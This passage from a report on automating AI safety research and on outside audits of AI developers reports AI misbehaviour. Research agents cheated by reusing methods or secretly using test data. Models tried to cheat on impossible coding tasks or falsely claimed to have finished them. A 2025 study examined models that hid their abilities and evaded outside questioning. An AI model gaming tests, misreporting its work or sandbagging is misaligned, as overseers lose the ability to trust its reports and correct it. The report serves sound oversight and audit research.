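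According to Anthropic, nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents outperformed human researchers, but they could do so only because somebody already had the correct answers and could score every attempt.

Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to ten known faults, including deception, flattery and making things up. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and received a score. The score was based on three to five tests, each measuring the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking the root, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one test and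 ignoring another. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

The agents found effective methods for all ten faults. The leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one test to work on, their methods did not work on other tests. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

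That comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test it, whereas the agents' best result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this, and saw the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests and agents search for methods. They also found that agents were no more successful when they started from a human idea.

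The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or by secretly using test data. A monitor had to approve each method's code before training, but the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8. It could have approved tricks that the model fails to recognise as cheating, so 2.4% is a minimum. The hidden tests matter more than the monitor here, because the operating system kept them out of the agents' reach.

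### Judgement without a score

Choosing what to research is harder to grade. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that ready-made AI judges did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, at predicting which of two research ideas a scientist would prefer. Training on experts' preferences may help, since a fairly small model trained this way did better by 14 percentage points on average. The trained models also predicted preferences better than one conference reviewer typically predicts another's. But a model trained on experts' preferences will also learn their mistaken ones. If a psychology journal had trained a judge on its reviewers' verdicts in 2010, the judge would probably have approved papers that later failed to replicate.

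This is close to the central argument of Bowkis and colleagues, who distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people recognise a good result when they see one. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether a powerful model is safe is probably one of them, because researchers can't test the model by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about whether the powerful model is safe.

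Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train models for such judgements and find problems with both. A developer could train a model on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over, but would have to grade the hard task to find out whether it had. Or the developer could break the judgement into smaller questions, for instance by having two models debate until a person can settle one decisive point. But some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. The problem gets worse if models also begin to design the tests, because a flaw in a test would affect all the later research that relies on it.

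Current models also overstate their results. According to developers' own system cards, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29%. People can catch this fairly easily when they know the task is impossible.

The best argument for automated checking is that automated research can also test the checkers. A developer can plant faults in a model or in research, as Schroter's team did with medical papers, and count how many the reviewers find. Agents make it cheap to repeat this thousands of times with different faults and reviewers. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid a human researcher. People also share blind spots, make fuzzy judgements badly, and are too few to study every new model thoroughly.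 If AI development continues at its present speed, very little checking may happen unless it is automated.

Bowkis and colleagues accept part of this reply. They propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team, also using AI, tries to find them. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because they agreed that research without a clear score is more dangerous to automate. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how far success with planted faults can be trusted. Somebody has to think of a fault to plant it, so a review that finds 95% of planted faults may find far fewer of the kind nobody has thought of. The reply is convincing for deception, flattery and other failures that developers can already define and measure. It is much less convincing for the overall verdict that a new model is safe, because the important faults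 may be ones that neither the models nor the people testing them know to look for.

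## Outside assessment of AI developers

Government institutes and non-profit evaluators already test leading AI models, and commercial auditors will soon do so too. As of December 2026, most of this testing is voluntary for the developer. No American law in force requires developers to give outside assessors access, though Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. The European Union can already demand access to a model.

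### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for the US government. In May 2026 the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on fees from the companies. But the companies decide whether to take part, what to hand over, and whether to release a model.

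The US government has also drawn up a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would see the details. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation asked the president to publish the framework. Keeping particular test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to answer them, but secrecy about who chooses the tests or what happens when a model fails one is harder to defend.

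Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research negotiate their own access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting contracts as one-off deals whose terms the public rarely sees, and notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR has said that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. Not being paid gives it less of a conflict of interest than a paid auditor, but a developer that dislikes a report can still offer less access next time. When METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which it said was not true of its other reports.

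Outside evaluation can help a developer find problems before the evaluators have read anything. Anthropic found the gap in its own search for break-ins while preparing material for METR.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

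The code's signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators themselves. They can skip the outside test if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, or if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The second exception applies only to models that are no more capable than the earlier one, so developers should not be able to use one generation's clean result to avoid outside testing of a stronger successor.

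Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The developer neither chooses nor pays these examiners, so their work comes closest to an outside check. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

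### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Earlier versions of California's and New York's laws on advanced AI included mandatory audits, but legislators removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains the amendments. Large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they can lawfully answer that none did.

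In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to mandate audits of AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit is not an outside check. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Professional rules also barred Arthur Andersen from charging fees that depended on its audit findings, but it still had a conflict of interest because it wanted to keep its clients. The Illinois rules don't address this conflict, since they let a developer rehire a lenient auditor every year.

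The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can forbid copying, removing documents or even taking notes. After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish it with any trade secrets and security-sensitive passages blacked out. State officials also get the redacted version. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows.

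The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and reported properly on new models. The developer writes the framework itself, covering a list of required topics, so an auditor could find the developer fully compliant without testing any models. The auditor cannot delay a release, and the audit provisions set no deadline for completing the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue.

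The law's rules on incident reporting may prove more useful. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The public can also report incidents, which gives officials some evidence that neither the developer nor its auditor controls.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. Under one of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the state will set criteria by 2028 for designating expert assessors, but no company has to hire one. Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies have some reason to use it, because courts can consider an audit in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. The working groups that advise on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well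 as safety experts, so AI companies will help define the standards they are assessed against.

The other law requires auditors who assess compliance with California law to register from 2029. They may not seek or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that provision. The leak of inspection plans to KPMG showed the danger that the longer ban would have addressed.

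OpenAI has endorsed a federal bill that would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a two-page voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

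NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted in the article, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the companies' recent hacking incidents.

In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody had set a date for the auditors to finish.

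| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who controls publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and British institutes | Government, if the developer takes part | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement | None under the voluntary agreements |
| METR | Developer and METR agree | Mainly donors | Depends on the contract | None |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Mostly the developer | None |
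| European Commission | Commission | Taxpayers | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer must publish, with redactions | None |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Not specified | None |

### Assessors that use the companies' models

Outside assessors increasingly rely on AI models made by the companies they assess. METR, for example, used an OpenAI model in its investigation of an OpenAI agent. Britain's institute built some of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model questions the model under test and another scores the conversation.

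This can give the outside assessor the same blind spot as the developer. In the earlier example of two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults, if their misses had a correlation of 0.75, the assessor would catch only one-fifth of what the developer missed, instead of the four-fifths it would catch if their misses were independent. Nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work, and using a competitor's model would probably solve only part of the problem.

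Evaluators can hardly avoid using AI, because they have too much material to read themselves. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for an auditor to see. This protects secrets, but if the developer supplies the summarising model, the auditor will not know what it left out. Illinois auditors must describe their methods, but the law doesn't specifically require them to name the models they used.

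### Proposals based on other industries

Raji and colleagues looked at how audit systems in other fields select auditors, pay them and give them access. They cited the Gujarat trial as evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. The trial supports this, but it can't show that random assignment and central payment would be enough without repeat measurements. Repeat measurements should be easier with AI than with factory chimneys, because a second evaluator can run the same tests on an identical copy of the model. None of the American audit laws requires these repeat tests.

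In 2024 Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to work out which checks governments should do themselves. They recommended that public bodies carry out safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private auditors under public oversight handle company governance and security. They estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. This division makes sense because a paid auditor's conflict of interest could do the most damage in the most sensitive tests. But public funding doesn't guarantee independence or good judgement, as the SEC's replacement of most of the PCAOB's board and the blind spot in the government's face-recognition tests show.

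Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit is worth. Level 1 is the best current practice, which relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more private information, trust fewer company statements and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

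Such labels might have shown investors how little Arthur Andersen's clean report covered. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on developers. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain business from mandatory audits, though these recommendations would also restrict them.

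David Manheim and colleagues argued in 2024 that publishing more audit standards could do harm, because AI companies would face many inconsistent standards and could ignore those they disliked. They proposed a permanent board to develop and update the standards. Such a board could prevent the vague standards that undermined the old accounting reviews, but it would need better protection from AI companies than the Public Oversight Board had from the accounting firms.

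Some advocates make too much of the comparison with accounting. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's collapse as a reason to trust auditors, who know that one fraud can destroy them. But Andersen had the same reason to be careful and still approved Enron's accounts. Scandals also don't always destroy audit firms, since KPMG survived one over leaked inspection plans.

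### Objections to outside audits

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and with security firms that try to break into their systems. But strict controls can make an audit hard to review. If an Illinois developer forbade its auditor to take notes or keep copies, anyone who later inspected the audit would have few records to examine.

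Qualified assessors are also scarce, and many of the people who understand these systems best work for the developers or used to. A long ban on moving between developers and auditors would make auditors more independent but shrink the supply further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors pool their expertise by working in groups. Larger public institutes could also train people outside the companies, though this would take years.

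The rules may be out of date before anyone applies them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors laws that make developers publish their safety commitments, because detailed rules can't keep up. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a published commitment has limited use unless someone checks it. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could miss several models. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after major releases or incidents.

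The most serious objection is that audits may reassure people without testing much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Levels of assurance only partly answer this objection, because they describe how closely an auditor looked, not how many faults the auditor would have missed.

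Assessors can measure that by testing themselves. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained several models, some of which hid their abilities, and asked another team to identify the deceptive ones, which it could not do reliably. Questioning the models from outside failed when a deceptive model imitated a weaker one well. Briefly training the models on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which led to false alarms. An assessor who may only send questions to a model can't use this method, so a developer's limits on access can determine which faults an outside assessor can find.
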